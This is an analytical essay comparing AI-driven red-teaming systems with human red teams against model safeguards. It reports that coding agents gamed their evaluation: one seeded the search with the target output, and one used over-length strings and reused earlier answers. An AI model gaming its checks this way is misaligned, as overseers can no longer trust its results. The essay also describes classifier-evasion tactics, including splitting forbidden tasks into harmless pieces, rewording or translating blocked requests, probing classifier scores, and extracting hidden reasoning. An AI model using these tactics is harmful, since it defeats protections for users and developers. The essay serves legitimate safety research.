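For *Claudini* (2026), researchers at the MATS research programme, two institutes in Tübingen and Imperial College London set coding agents to work on attack algorithms. These are programs that search for a short string, often gibberish, that makes a model produce a chosen output when somebody adds it to the input. They need access to the target's weights, so an outsider can't run them directly against a closed model such as Claude. The search tries to reduce a number called the loss:

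L(x) = −Σ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁).

Here x is the whole input, including the string. The pieces of the chosen output are t₁, t₂ and so on, and p is the probability the model gives each piece. A loss near 0 means the model is almost certain to produce that output.

The agent began with 33 published algorithms, their scores and a program that tested new algorithms with a fixed amount of computing power. It wrote an algorithm, ran the test and read the result, then repeated the process for 100 or more versions. People stepped in only if it got stuck or cheated. The main experiments used Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

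One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The agent developed its algorithms on a single harmful query, and the researchers tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best algorithms from two separate agent runs got 75% and 80% of these past the safeguard, compared with 47.5% for the best earlier algorithm.

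The other main target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, an open model trained to resist prompt injection. The agent developed its algorithms without working on this model, using three unrelated models where the task was to force random output. Its best algorithm then succeeded in all 50 test cases on Meta-SecAlign, compared with 82% for the best earlier algorithm after automatic tuning of its settings. The goal was easier than a real attacker's, since the target only had to output one fixed word. The researchers also entered the attack strings directly as tokens, the numerical units that models read, and typing the same string as text doesn't always produce the same tokens.

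The first version of *Claudini*, from March 2026, reported a much bigger lead for the agents. Its abstract gave 40% for the agents against 10% or less for the older algorithms on the safeguard model, and 100% against 56% on Meta-SecAlign. In the June version, the older algorithms do far better, and the agents' best result on the safeguard model doubles. Any claim that agents beat human-made methods depends heavily on how well the researchers run those methods, and *Claudini* recommends comparing new attacks with tuned versions of old ones.

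The updated paper also repeats the research loop with other models. The table gives the loss on new random outputs for Qwen2.5-7B, where lower is better.

| Who developed the algorithm | Loss on new outputs |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.10 |
| People, with automatic tuning | 2.45 |
| GLM-5.1 | 3.64 |
| People, without tuning | 4.02 |

Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has publicly available weights. Its lead over Opus in the table is too small to mean much, but it also did better on the smaller version of Meta-SecAlign, with 92% against 84%. The researchers ran it on a $20 subscription, compared with $200 for Claude Code, although each run also needed five data-centre graphics processors. People outside the leading laboratories can therefore do this kind of research. However, GLM-5.1, another open-weight model, didn't beat the tuned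 older algorithm.

### An attacker that learns during the attack

In all these experiments the attacker's weights stayed fixed, so anything it learned had to fit in its notes or its conversation. In *Red-TTT* (October 2026), Hu, Li and colleagues let the attacker's weights change while it worked on a request. The attacker, a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B, went through a step of reinforcement learning after each batch of attempts. The researchers discarded what the attacker had learned before starting on the next request.

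They compared this with an attacker that had the same 120 attempts per request but never learned. They also tried three starting points: Qwen with plain instructions, Qwen with a rewriting scheme other researchers published in 2024, and a version of Qwen that others had already trained to attack. The targets were Llama-3-8B, gpt-oss-20b, GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The table shows the share of HarmBench requests that each attacker got the target to comply with, averaged over the four targets.

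| Starting point | One attempt | 120 attempts, no learning | 120 attempts, with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 5.5% | 38.1% | 57.3% |
| Published rewriting scheme | 10.0% | 68.3% | 80.9% |
| Trained to attack beforehand | 10.1% | 61.4% | 79.0% |

Learning raised the average success rate across the three starting points from 55.9% to 72.4%. Success rose in all 12 combinations of starting point and target, by 9 to 23 percentage points. The learning attacker also broke 23% to 69% of the requests that the fixed attacker had failed to break in 120 attempts, depending on the combination. Hu and colleagues tested larger budgets in only one combination, where the fixed attacker needed about 17 times as many attempts to match the learning attacker.

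The same classifier helped reward the attacker and count its successes, so the attacker might have learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes. Hu and colleagues checked this by having a Gemini model rescore the replies to the attacker with plain instructions. The learning attacker still scored higher.

A small general model with plain instructions rarely succeeds on its first attempt. Repeated attempts alone raise its success rate to 38%, and learning as it goes raises it to 57%. The published rewriting scheme raises it to 68% without any learning, so in this experiment a human-designed method helped more than learning did. Combining the two also worked well.

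The learning depended on careful human design. With plain instructions against Llama-3-8B, the full method succeeded on 66% of the requests, compared with 49% for the fixed attacker. When Hu and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time, its success rate fell to between 46% and 56%.

PAIR and TAP, two related older methods that show the attacker its past failures, did worse than 120 separate attempts. This seems to conflict with the results of Kritz and colleagues, whose attackers improved by reading about their failures, and with OpenAI's finding that an attacker did better when it saw the result of each query. The attacker's size may explain the difference. A frontier model can often work out what to try next from a failed conversation, while a model with 7 billion parameters may need its weights updated to get the same benefit.

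Training can also make small models strong attackers, so general ability is only one route to attacking skill. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024, since updated), a survey, describes attackers with only 1 billion parameters that, after reinforcement learning, jailbroke much larger models.

### Do models invent attacks or recombine them?

*Claudini* provides the most direct evidence because the researchers could trace how each algorithm developed from earlier ones. Most versions only changed the settings of an existing algorithm, and most of the progress came from this tuning and from combining parts of published methods. Opus and Kimi, working separately, arrived at the same combination of two published methods.

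New ideas were rare, and most were ways to restart a search that had got stuck. Some of these were new only to this field. For example, one of the best algorithms against the safeguard model used iterated local search, a general technique that *Claudini* traces to a 2003 handbook.

The researchers also removed most of the library, leaving the agents with one algorithm from 2023 and internet access. Opus's best loss on the random-output task rose from 0.12 to 2.12, and GPT-5.5's rose from 1.06 to 6.03. Neither agent matched the loss of 1.41 that a simple tuning program had reached with an older algorithm, though that program had better starting material. Opus still did better than the strongest older algorithm at its default settings, which had a loss of 3.78, partly by finding another published method online.

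The agents did find unexpected ways to improve their scores, but the most surprising ones often exploited the test itself. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 started the search with the desired output already in the input, which gave a very low loss without a better algorithm. On Meta-SecAlign, that version did worse than the tuned older algorithms. In one run, after about 95 versions, Claude began using longer strings than the rules allowed and starting from the answers of earlier runs. This lowered its training loss but didn't help on new queries.

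*Claudini* suggests that the research loop may have limited the agents. They had to run a complete attack to test each idea, whereas a human researcher would look at partial results and follow up anything odd. The paper therefore treats its results as a lower bound on what agents can do. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't try a looser loop, so it's unknown whether one would have produced more original attacks.

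Evidence of originality in conversational attacks is even weaker. Kritz and colleagues report that some of their models' messages were unlike anything human red teamers or algorithms would produce, and that o3 packed many tricks into a single message. They base this on reading examples and don't measure how often it happened. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that attackers of this kind usually work from examples chosen by people and broadly follow human strategies.

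On this evidence, a generally capable model can apply, tune and combine known attacks without special training, but the attacks still rest mostly on human ideas. None of these experiments could remove what the models had learned about jailbreaks from their original training data, so it is hard to know what attacks a model would invent without that knowledge.

The lack of originality is not very reassuring for a developer. The human methods are public, and Opus looked one up without being prompted to. A new combination of methods can also defeat a model that resists each one separately. One of the algorithms that succeeded in every test case on Meta-SecAlign-70B was the combination that Opus and Kimi had both found, in which only the settings were new.

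## Do models' attacks beat those of human red teams?

Models beat human red teams in the head-to-head tests that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026. The margin is harder to judge because the people and the models seldom had the same access, time or rules. As recently as 2025, two papers that compared people with automated attacks reached opposite conclusions.

### People and programs up to 2025

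For a while, human red teamers had an advantage because they could hold a conversation, while most automated attacks sent only one message. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), researchers hired experts to attack defended models through an ordinary chat window, with up to three people working independently. The experts got past the defences by spreading their attacks over several messages. Few automated attacks did this at the time, so the study mostly showed that the defences' makers had tested them too narrowly. Models could soon do this too. In 2025, Hagendorff and colleagues tested reasoning models that held ten-message conversations with their targets.

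*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) is the best-known evidence in favour of human red teams. It tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. Several kinds of automated search, including reinforcement learning, beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time when tuned to each one. The researchers also ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants, who together beat every defence they attacked.

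A crowd of 500 can have a perfect combined record even if its typical member nearly always fails, because adding people works like adding attempts.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla and colleagues, 2025) found that automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. It analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users at 30 challenges on Crucible, a website where people practise attacking AI systems. Only 5.2% of the users automated anything. On some challenges that called for creative reasoning, successful manual approaches were about five times as fast as successful automated ones.

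Crucible's users chose whether to automate. Those who can write a program to attack a chatbot probably know more about attacking chatbots than the average visitor, and tend to write one for the challenges where it helps. Some of the 22-point gap therefore reflects who automated and on which challenges. People also directed the automated attacks: a user picked the challenge, wrote the script and decided what to change when it failed.

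Nasr and colleagues found that a large crowd did better than search programs, while Mulla and colleagues found that people who had scripts did better than people who didn't. Both findings can be true because they come from different comparisons. Neither is much evidence of how well an attacker built on a 2026 frontier model would do, since it can read a failed conversation and choose what to try next.

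### Thousands of hours against Anthropic's classifiers

The longest public record of human red-teaming covers attacks on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters. In the first programme, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on many forbidden requests with only small changes. Nobody found one that met the requirement of getting detailed answers to all ten of Anthropic's forbidden questions. When graders required about as much detail as an unguarded model would give, nobody got answers to more than six.

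That target was a prototype, and Anthropic acknowledged that the system refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. A filter that blocks more requests is harder to get past, so the 3,000 hours overstate how well a usable product would have held up. In February 2025, the company opened a more practical version to the public for about a week. Four participants passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

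Red teamers spent 1,700 hours on the 2026 version of Constitutional Classifiers, described in Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, and found one high-risk weakness. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) later broke Constitutional Classifiers with a fully automated method.

Total hours are a poor measure of a red team's strength because 3,000 hours could come from beginners or specialists. A count of successful jailbreaks can also mislead, because disguising a request often makes the model worse at answering it. Anthropic found that some jailbreaking methods lowered a model's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74% to as little as 32%. Anthropic therefore scores how severe a jailbreak is, as well as whether it worked, in its later comparisons.

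### GPT-Red on a public competition's scenarios

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a public competition held in late 2025, which Dziemian and colleagues describe in *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (2026). Wallace and colleagues removed each human-written attack, had a model write a new one for the same scenario, and ran it against GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model that had also been a target in the competition.

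The comparison included three versions of the automated attacker. GPT-5.5, writing one attack with no way to query the target, roughly matched the human competitors' average success rate. It did considerably better with GPT-Red's query tool. GPT-Red had the highest success rate and substantially outperformed the humans.

The first of these results is perhaps the most surprising. GPT-5.5, a general model that OpenAI hadn't trained as an attacker, matched people who had entered a hacking contest, and it did so without seeing how the target reacted. The other two results show what feedback and training add. People could also have used feedback, so a fair comparison would let both sides see the target's reactions the same number of times.

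GPT-Red and the human attackers didn't have equal access to the target. GPT-Red can often see the target's word probabilities, which an entrant in a public competition wouldn't normally get. It had also been trained against a range of OpenAI's own past models, up to GPT-5.5, so the target was either one of those models or a close relative. The scenarios and goals were new to it, however.

The competitors may also have had less reason to perfect an attack on GPT-5.1, since they could attack other models too, while GPT-Red could tailor each attack to one known target. But the comparison is still better controlled than most, because the scenarios fixed both the goal and where the attack would go for both sides.

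The comparison between GPT-Red and people covers only one kind of attack, in scenarios involving agents that call software tools. OpenAI hasn't published a similar comparison for jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, attacks hidden in images and attacks spread over several messages. They also caution that their result doesn't make GPT-Red universally better than people, who might think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it never generates.

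Two other results from the same work can't be used to compare people with GPT-Red. When OpenAI replayed the competition's human-written attacks against the newer GPT-5.6, none of them worked, though the grader wrongly marked one as a success. GPT-Red succeeded a little under 4% of the time against GPT-5.6 in similar scenarios. But the human attacks were months old and their writers had never seen GPT-5.6, while GPT-Red could query it and adapt. A fair comparison would require people to attack GPT-5.6 directly too.

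OpenAI also compared GPT-Red with plain GPT-5.5 on ten tasks that involved stealing data from its coding agent, Codex. Both attackers could move between tasks and carry over what they had learned, and each had three runs from a fresh start. They did about equally well on the easy tasks, but on the harder ones GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks. If the same holds elsewhere, specialised training matters most against well-defended targets, where human testers have also been getting stuck.

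### How Anvil works

Anthropic's attacker, Anvil, instead relies mainly on Claude's general ability to reason and act as an agent. It extends an earlier Anthropic tool called the Investigator Agent. According to 智东西, Anvil starts many separate Claude sessions that attack the same target in parallel. Researchers can suggest opening strategies, such as spreading a request over several messages or writing in another language. Each session then adapts to the target's replies.

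In the cybersecurity tests, Anvil mostly used two tactics. It split a forbidden job into smaller pieces that each looked harmless, moving on to the next piece once one got through. It also reworded or translated blocked requests until some version got past the classifier. More than 84% of its sessions included at least five attempts in a row to find the limits of what the classifier would allow. A patient person could use the same tactics, but few people would repeat them thousands of times.

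The software around the model matters a lot. Anthropic's best previous attacker could back up and retry part of a conversation, but it had no tools for probing the classifier's scores or exploring complex strategies. It completed 75 of 124 cybersecurity tasks, while Anvil completed 118 with a similar budget. Anvil also generally succeeded more often when Anthropic built it on a stronger version of Claude. This supports the idea that attacking skill grows with general ability. It is more direct evidence than the experiments by Kritz and colleagues, in which each new model was both the attacker and the target.

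Anvil also needs a version of Claude with its safeguards turned off. When Anthropic turned them on for the attacking model, they blocked 97% of the red-teaming sessions, 85% of them at the first message. An outsider trying to copy Anvil using the public version of Claude would therefore struggle to get started.

### Dangerous biology questions

Anthropic announced the biology result in October 2026, in an update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. The company had run bug bounties on its biological weapons classifiers between April 20 and September 11. It then gave Anvil the same eight questions and the same three generations of classifiers, for a total of 24 question-classifier pairs. Anvil beat the best human submission on 23 pairs and tied it on one, after 24 to 48 hours of work.

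At face value, luck can't explain that. If the two sides were evenly matched and every pair were a separate coin toss, the chance that Anvil would win all 23 untied pairs would be

(1/2)²³ ≈ 1 in 8.4 million.

But the pairs aren't independent, because each question appears three times and an attack that beats one classifier may well beat another. If each question is counted once, Anvil won all eight, which would happen by chance one time in 256. Even that figure overstates the evidence if a single approach worked on several questions, as a universal jailbreak would. The result is still strong evidence that Anvil did better on this set, though it is closer to a handful of independent wins than to 23.

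The number of wins also doesn't show how large they were. In the bounty described earlier, people found a serious jailbreak for only one of the eight questions, and where they had found little or nothing, Anvil could win with a modest result. But 智东西 reports that Anvil's jailbreaks were more severe on average at equal numbers of requests, so Anvil didn't win simply by sending more. Anvil also usually carried out the same ideas better. Claude sorted samples of both sides' attacks into strategies, and Anvil had the higher average score on 21 of the 30 that both sides had used. The people also used strategies that Anvil never tried.

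Anthropic separately compared the two best candidates for a universal jailbreak from its latest bounty with three that Anvil had found. Anvil's were more severe on average. Five attacks are too few to show much about what people or models typically produce, but the most severe one came from Anvil, and that is the kind developers worry about most.

Anvil and the human testers could be much closer in hours of effort than in calendar time. The bounty that lasted more than seven weeks took only 430 hours of people's time in total, about the same as one and a half people working full time. Anvil's 24 to 48 hours are elapsed time, during which many sessions ran at once. Ten sessions running for 48 hours would amount to 480 session-hours, slightly more than all the human testers put in.

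However, developers often need to test quickly. A company may have only hours or days to test a model before release, while people who want to misuse it have months afterwards. Hiring 50 specialists for a weekend is difficult, but running 50 more copies of Claude mostly just takes more computing power. Anvil's speed is therefore an advantage even if each of its sessions is no better than a good human tester's.

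The bounty's incentives probably had a smaller effect. Testers who have earned a payment have little reason to make the jailbreak more harmful, whereas Anvil can keep trying for a higher score. This would matter more if testers had often earned the full payment and stopped, but in the 430-hour bounty they could still have earned much more on most questions. Some may have decided the money wasn't worth the effort, which would also lower the human score without showing that people were unable to do better.

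### Cyberattack tasks

In the cybersecurity tests, the target had to carry out an attack inside a simulation without triggering the safety classifiers, which is harder than answering a question. The comparison with people paired each of six tasks with each of four model set-ups, for 24 pairs. Outside expert teams tried 22 and reported success in 11. Anvil succeeded in all 24, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours to reach its first success on each.

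Anthropic then reviewed the experts' records and discounted nine of their 11 successes. In those nine, the experts had used another model, with weaker safeguards or none, to write or run some of the attack code. Anthropic counted a breach only if the guarded model had done every step of the attack itself, which cut the experts' successes from 11 to two.

| Rule | Experts | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
| Helper models allowed | 11 of 22 | 24 of 24 |
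| Guarded model must do every step | 2 of 22 | 24 of 24 |

The strict rule makes sense for testing safeguards. If an unguarded model can write the dangerous code, the guarded model may have contributed nothing that its safeguards were supposed to withhold. Similarly, if an unguarded program wrote most of a pupil's essay and the school's homework helper only tidied the spelling, we would learn very little about the helper's filter.

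A criminal trying to break into a company would use every model available, and an attack that combined a guarded and an unguarded model could do just as much damage. At least some of the nine discounted cases could therefore matter when judging how dangerous the guarded model is in the real world, depending on how much it added in each.

It also matters whether the experts were working under the strict rule from the start. If they thought helper models were allowed, they had no reason to work without them, and they might have been able to produce some of the nine discounted attacks unaided. Discounting all nine would then understate what the experts could do.

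The rule is difficult to apply to Anvil, too. Its attacker is a capable Claude with its safeguards off, and one of the attacker's main tactics is to break a forbidden job into harmless-looking pieces. The guarded model may carry out every piece, but choosing the pieces and their order is a large part of planning an attack. Anthropic counted all 24 of Anvil's successes as meeting the rule. Someone stricter could argue that the attacker supplied part of the expertise, much as the experts' helper models did.

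Anvil still did better than the experts. Even with helper models allowed, the experts succeeded in half of the pairs they tried, while Anvil succeeded in every one. Anvil also completed all the other tasks the experts had failed, which involved the Firefox browser and a benchmark of past flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine.

The limited number of requests the experts sent is a more serious problem. 智东西 reports that two outside teams spent more than 225 hours and sent more than 42,000 requests in a cybersecurity test without finding a universal jailbreak for either of two recent Anthropic models, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. If those were the teams in this comparison, they sent about 1,900 requests for each of the 22 pairs. On the hardest of Anthropic's cybersecurity benchmarks, Anvil needed an average of about 2,800 messages per task against a guarded model. The tasks differed, so the two numbers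 aren't directly comparable, but they are close enough to suggest that the experts may sometimes have stopped before an attacker as good as Anvil would have succeeded.

### Hidden reasoning

In Anthropic's third comparison, the attackers tried to get a guarded model to print the private reasoning it writes before it answers. Developers often hide this text, partly because a competitor could use it to train its own model. The tasks covered mathematics, science and programming, and a leak counted as substantial if its completeness score passed a set threshold.

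| | Anvil | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Requests before the first substantial leak | 435 | about 102,200 |
| Requests in total | about 132,000 | about 2.04 million |

The first row gives the 1-to-235 ratio in 智东西's headline. The worst leaks the experts found were about as severe as the worst Anvil found, but Anvil was more efficient and could break more tasks.

Two million requests are too many to type by hand, and the experts evidently used software to send many of theirs through the programming interface. They took more than 27 hours to find their first substantial leak. If they sent the 102,200 requests in roughly that time, they averaged about one a second. The comparison was therefore between people and a model that both used scripts, much like comparing the automated users on Crucible with an attacker that could also reason about the replies.

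It also makes the number of requests a questionable measure of the experts' effort. When a script can send one request a second, there is little reason to limit them, and a team might send the same message hundreds of times to see whether the model ever fails. Anvil generates reasoning about each reply before it writes the next message, so each of its requests uses much more computing power. Comparing request counts therefore favours the attacker that does more reasoning between requests. Request count is the right measure if sending too many would get an account banned. Otherwise, money or hours would be more informative.

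A single first success is also a very noisy measure of skill. Suppose each request has the same small chance p of producing a leak, independently of the others. The number of requests T before the first leak then has

mean = 1/p and standard deviation ≈ 1/p.

The typical error is as large as the quantity itself. A team that needs 10,000 requests on average will often get lucky after 1,000 or have to wait for 30,000. If two equally skilled teams race, the chance that one takes at least r times as long as the other is

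2 / (1 + r).

For r = 10, about 18% of races between identical teams would end with one team appearing ten times better than the other.

A ratio of 235 is harder to explain by luck, because by the same formula, equally skilled sides would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. But the single race gives only a rough estimate of the advantage. Under these assumptions, a 95% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from about 6 to about 9,200. The data reasonably support the conclusion that Anvil needed far fewer requests, but not that it was 235 times as efficient.

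Real searches violate the assumptions, mostly in ways that add noise. Requests within a session build on each other. Some tasks also leak far more easily than others, so a team's results depend heavily on which task it happens to try first. An expert who starts with the hardest task could use up 100,000 requests before trying an easy one, while Anvil, which spreads its sessions over many tasks, would quickly reach the easiest.

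By the time Anvil had sent as many requests as the experts needed for their first substantial leak, it had succeeded on at least 38 of its 76 tasks. Its early success was therefore unlikely to be a fluke, since a count of 38 is much less affected by chance than a single waiting time, which can depend on one lucky message. The comparison still leaves open how many tasks the experts had broken by the end of their two million requests, and whether they were trying to cover many tasks or to find one good leak.

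### What the people could see

In all these contests, the attacking model came from the company that owned the target, which affects what each side could see. Suppose a classifier scores every message from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.5. If an outsider revises a message and its score drops from 0.97 to 0.70, the filter blocks both versions, and the outsider may give up on a promising idea. An attacker that can see the scores knows the revision helped. Anvil has tools for probing a classifier's scores, so if the bounty testers saw only the block messages, their task was harder.

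Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* provides some evidence that greater access to the target helps human red teamers too. The company gave American and British government red teamers prototypes of its safeguards before release, and several versions of its models, from completely unprotected to fully guarded. It found that deeper access let them discover more sophisticated weaknesses. Human experts with the same access to the target as Anvil might therefore narrow the gap.

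Whether the human red teamers should have that view depends on the purpose of the comparison. A developer deciding who should test its next release can give its own staff everything Anvil has, and would want to know who does better with equal access. If the aim is to estimate what criminals could find, people with ordinary accounts are the natural benchmark, and an attacker with inside knowledge is unrepresentative. The published results mix the two setups by comparing human outsiders with a model that has inside knowledge.

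Anvil may also have had help from earlier human work. Researchers can give it opening strategies, and Anthropic has years of submissions from its own testers. If some of those went into Anvil's starting instructions, the people in the bounty were competing partly against earlier testers' work. GPT-Red has a milder form of this advantage, since it started from a model trained on much of the published work on attacking AI systems.

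OpenAI and Anthropic each chose the tasks and rules for testing their own system, oversaw the scoring and announced the results. Anthropic also had a public goal that depended on the biology comparison. It had promised to build a strong internal red team by January 2027, and it judged for itself that it had done so. Somebody with no stake in the outcome might have matched the budgets more carefully, or settled the rule about helper models before the experts began.

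The companies' interests are mixed, though. Every win for Anvil was also a failure of Anthropic's safeguards, including three generations of classifiers that the company had used in its live products. A developer that only wanted to look good would have had reason to report that its filters had held. This makes it more believable that the attacks worked, but it doesn't show that the human red teamers had a fair chance to find them.

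## What do human red teams find that models miss?

Human red teams tried a wider range of attacks than Anvil did. Anthropic's researchers had Claude describe the methods in samples of both sides' attack transcripts and group them into 54 strategies. Only people used 18 of these, only Anvil used 6, and both used the other 30, 智东西 reports.

People came up with more strategies, but Anvil usually got more harmful results from the ones it used. The median score was 0.65 for strategies that only Anvil used and 0.38 for those that only people used. Anvil also scored higher on 21 of the 30 strategies that both used.

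These scores depend on both the quality of an idea and the skill of whoever carried it out. If a tester spends an afternoon on a new approach and scores 0.38, Anvil might have scored 0.6 with it, since Anvil usually did better when both used the same strategy. Anthropic could check this by giving Anvil the 18 human strategies to start from, which the system allows. If Anvil's scores stayed near 0.38, it lost little by never trying them. If they rose a lot, the testers had found valuable strategies that they couldn't fully exploit.

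The counts are also less exact than they look, because they come from samples. A strategy that appears in 1% of Anvil's sessions has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 100 sessions (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Anvil may have used some of the 18 strategies too rarely for them to appear in its sample.

The overlap gives a rough idea of how much both sides missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. If people and Anvil searched independently, and every strategy was equally easy to find, the same method gives

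48 × 36 / 30 ≈ 58 strategies in total,

or about four that neither side found. The real number is probably higher. People and Claude have learned from many of the same published attacks, so they are likely to overlook some of the same things.

### Claude as the sorter

Claude wrote Anvil's attacks, was the model behind the safeguards under attack, and sorted the results. The number of strategies depends on how finely Claude divided them. For example, it could count requests in Welsh and requests in Zulu as one strategy or two. The count of 18 would be too high if Claude divided the people's attacks more finely than Anvil's, and too low if it divided them less finely.

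Claude might also mistake a new kind of attack for a familiar strategy. The analysis would then count the attack as one both sides had found, and miss the kind of human contribution it was meant to measure. Anthropic could test for this by having people, or a model from another company, sort the same transcripts without knowing who wrote them.

### Attacks outside the rules

A human tester can point out what a test leaves out, but a model being trained to attack gets no reward for an attack its rules don't allow. Wallace and colleagues explain that OpenAI let GPT-Red change one tool response or a set of unprivileged files, but not a privileged file such as AGENTS.md, where a user keeps standing instructions for a coding agent.

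In the earlier example of an assistant that plans a party from a user's emails, a real intruder might send one email and also edit an entry in a shared calendar. Each change would look harmless until the assistant had read both. GPT-Red could not practise that attack because it required changing two tool responses.

Rules like these keep GPT-Red's attacks realistic, but they can also exclude some that work. Gibberish strings like those the *Claudini* agents' algorithms produced work on some models, but they would probably fail OpenAI's check that a jailbreak resembles a plausible conversation.

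Wallace and colleagues concede that people may think of attacks that GPT-Red doesn't, but their contest couldn't measure this. They report that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and people in 13%. Both sides worked on scenarios and goals that someone else had already set, so a person who noticed a danger outside those scenarios would have gained nothing by it.

GPT-Red got the agent for the vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red worked out how to fool the agent, but before it began, people had already chosen the machine, set all three goals, described the system and provided a simulation to practise on.

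### Harms the judge can't score

Training pushes an attacker toward whatever its judge rewards. GPT-Red's judge for jailbreaks scores how harmful an answer is, which works when a single answer contains the danger, but many harms don't come from a single answer. In an early exercise, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts who probed its model for dangerous information. It found that someone trying to cause harm might need many accurate pieces of information rather than one alarming answer. A judge that scores each answer separately could miss mild answers that are dangerous in combination. It could also give a high score to a frightening answer that contains a fatal mistake, unless it can detect errors in biology.

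One way to improve judging is to use several judges. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes automated attacks by the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The attacks covered 7,826 harmful goals. Five frontier models then reviewed every apparent success, and at least four had to agree before it counted.

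Suppose each judge wrongly accepts 5% of failed attacks. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least four of the five accept the same failed attack is

5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00003,

or about one in 33,000. If all five make the same mistakes, the chance is still 5%, and the extra judges add nothing. The panel also can't recover successes that the first check missed, since it reviews only the apparent successes. To find those, somebody has to read a sample of the attacks that supposedly failed.

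### Do related models share blind spots?

There is still little direct evidence that related models share blind spots, a concern Perez and colleagues raised in 2022. OpenAI trained and tested GPT-Red mainly on GPT models, and Anthropic used Anvil against safeguards for Claude. Neither result shows what another company's attacker model would have found on the same target.

A few results suggest that an outside attacker could help. In the study by Kritz and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 was the best attacking model against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, o3 may just have been a better attacker, and its success rate doesn't show whether it found weaknesses that a Claude model would miss.

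American and British government red teams also found what Anthropic calls "blind spots" in its filters. They broke up harmful text and hid the pieces among harmless material, in ways tailored to those filters. But the teams had unusually deep access and built their own automated tools, so this wasn't a clean comparison between people and a related model.

Other evidence suggests that switching to a different company's model may not help much. In *Claudini*, Claude Opus and Kimi, which come from different companies, arrived at the same combination of published methods. GPT-Red's best-known discovery was an attack that imitates the target's own reasoning. Wallace and colleagues note that three other researchers, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, discovered it independently at about the same time.

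If attackers miss things mainly because they all learned from the same literature, a second model trained on that literature will probably miss many of them too. In that case, the most useful human testers might be people from outside the field, such as a nurse or an accountant who knows what goes wrong in a particular workplace. This is a guess that neither Anvil's comparison nor GPT-Red's was designed to test.

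### Deciding what counts as a failure

People still have to decide what a safeguard should prevent. In June 2026, shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with a prompt. Anthropic replied that this wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

Willison (2026) quotes an article in The Atlantic about another disputed case. When testers gave Fable deliberately insecure code, it refused to review the code for security issues but agreed to fix it. The security expert Katie Moussouris called this "the model working as intended" for cyberdefence. Someone else could call it a bypass, since a model has to find a flaw before fixing it, and an attacker could use what the model finds.

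A more accurate judge wouldn't settle that dispute, because both sides could agree on what Fable did and still disagree about whether it should have done it. Anthropic later published a detailed list of the cyber harms that Fable 5's classifiers are and aren't designed to prevent, and a draft framework for rating how severe jailbreaks are. A judge model can apply a list like that, but somebody has to choose what goes on it, and users lose out whenever it blocks a legitimate use.

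People can also give an attacking model a better starting point. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red responds well to examples and to broad guidance on strategy. Anthropic reports that the government red teams' automated system turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Models seem particularly good at this kind of improvement, so even a poor human attack may be worth keeping. If so, the 18 strategies that only people used matter more as starting points than as finished attacks.

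### Are models taking over these tasks too?

Developers have already automated parts of this work. In 2024, OpenAI used a model to list attack goals, and GPT-Red's training software turns ordinary tasks into attack scenarios. The software produces far more scenarios than people could write by hand, but it can only convert tasks OpenAI already has.

The best evidence that human starting ideas may be unnecessary comes from research on fixing models rather than attacking them. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods to correct ten faults in small open models, including complying with jailbreaks and following prompt injections. Several agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours to propose methods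 for the same tests.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which people had proposed one. Anthropic reports that on deception, it closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for the human researchers. Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well.

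The direct contest was uneven because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. The comparison between the two groups of runs is more informative, but it supports a narrower conclusion. It suggests that agents don't need an expert to choose which idea to try first. Because both groups read the same survey of earlier research, which was full of human ideas, it can't show that agents would do as well without that human work.

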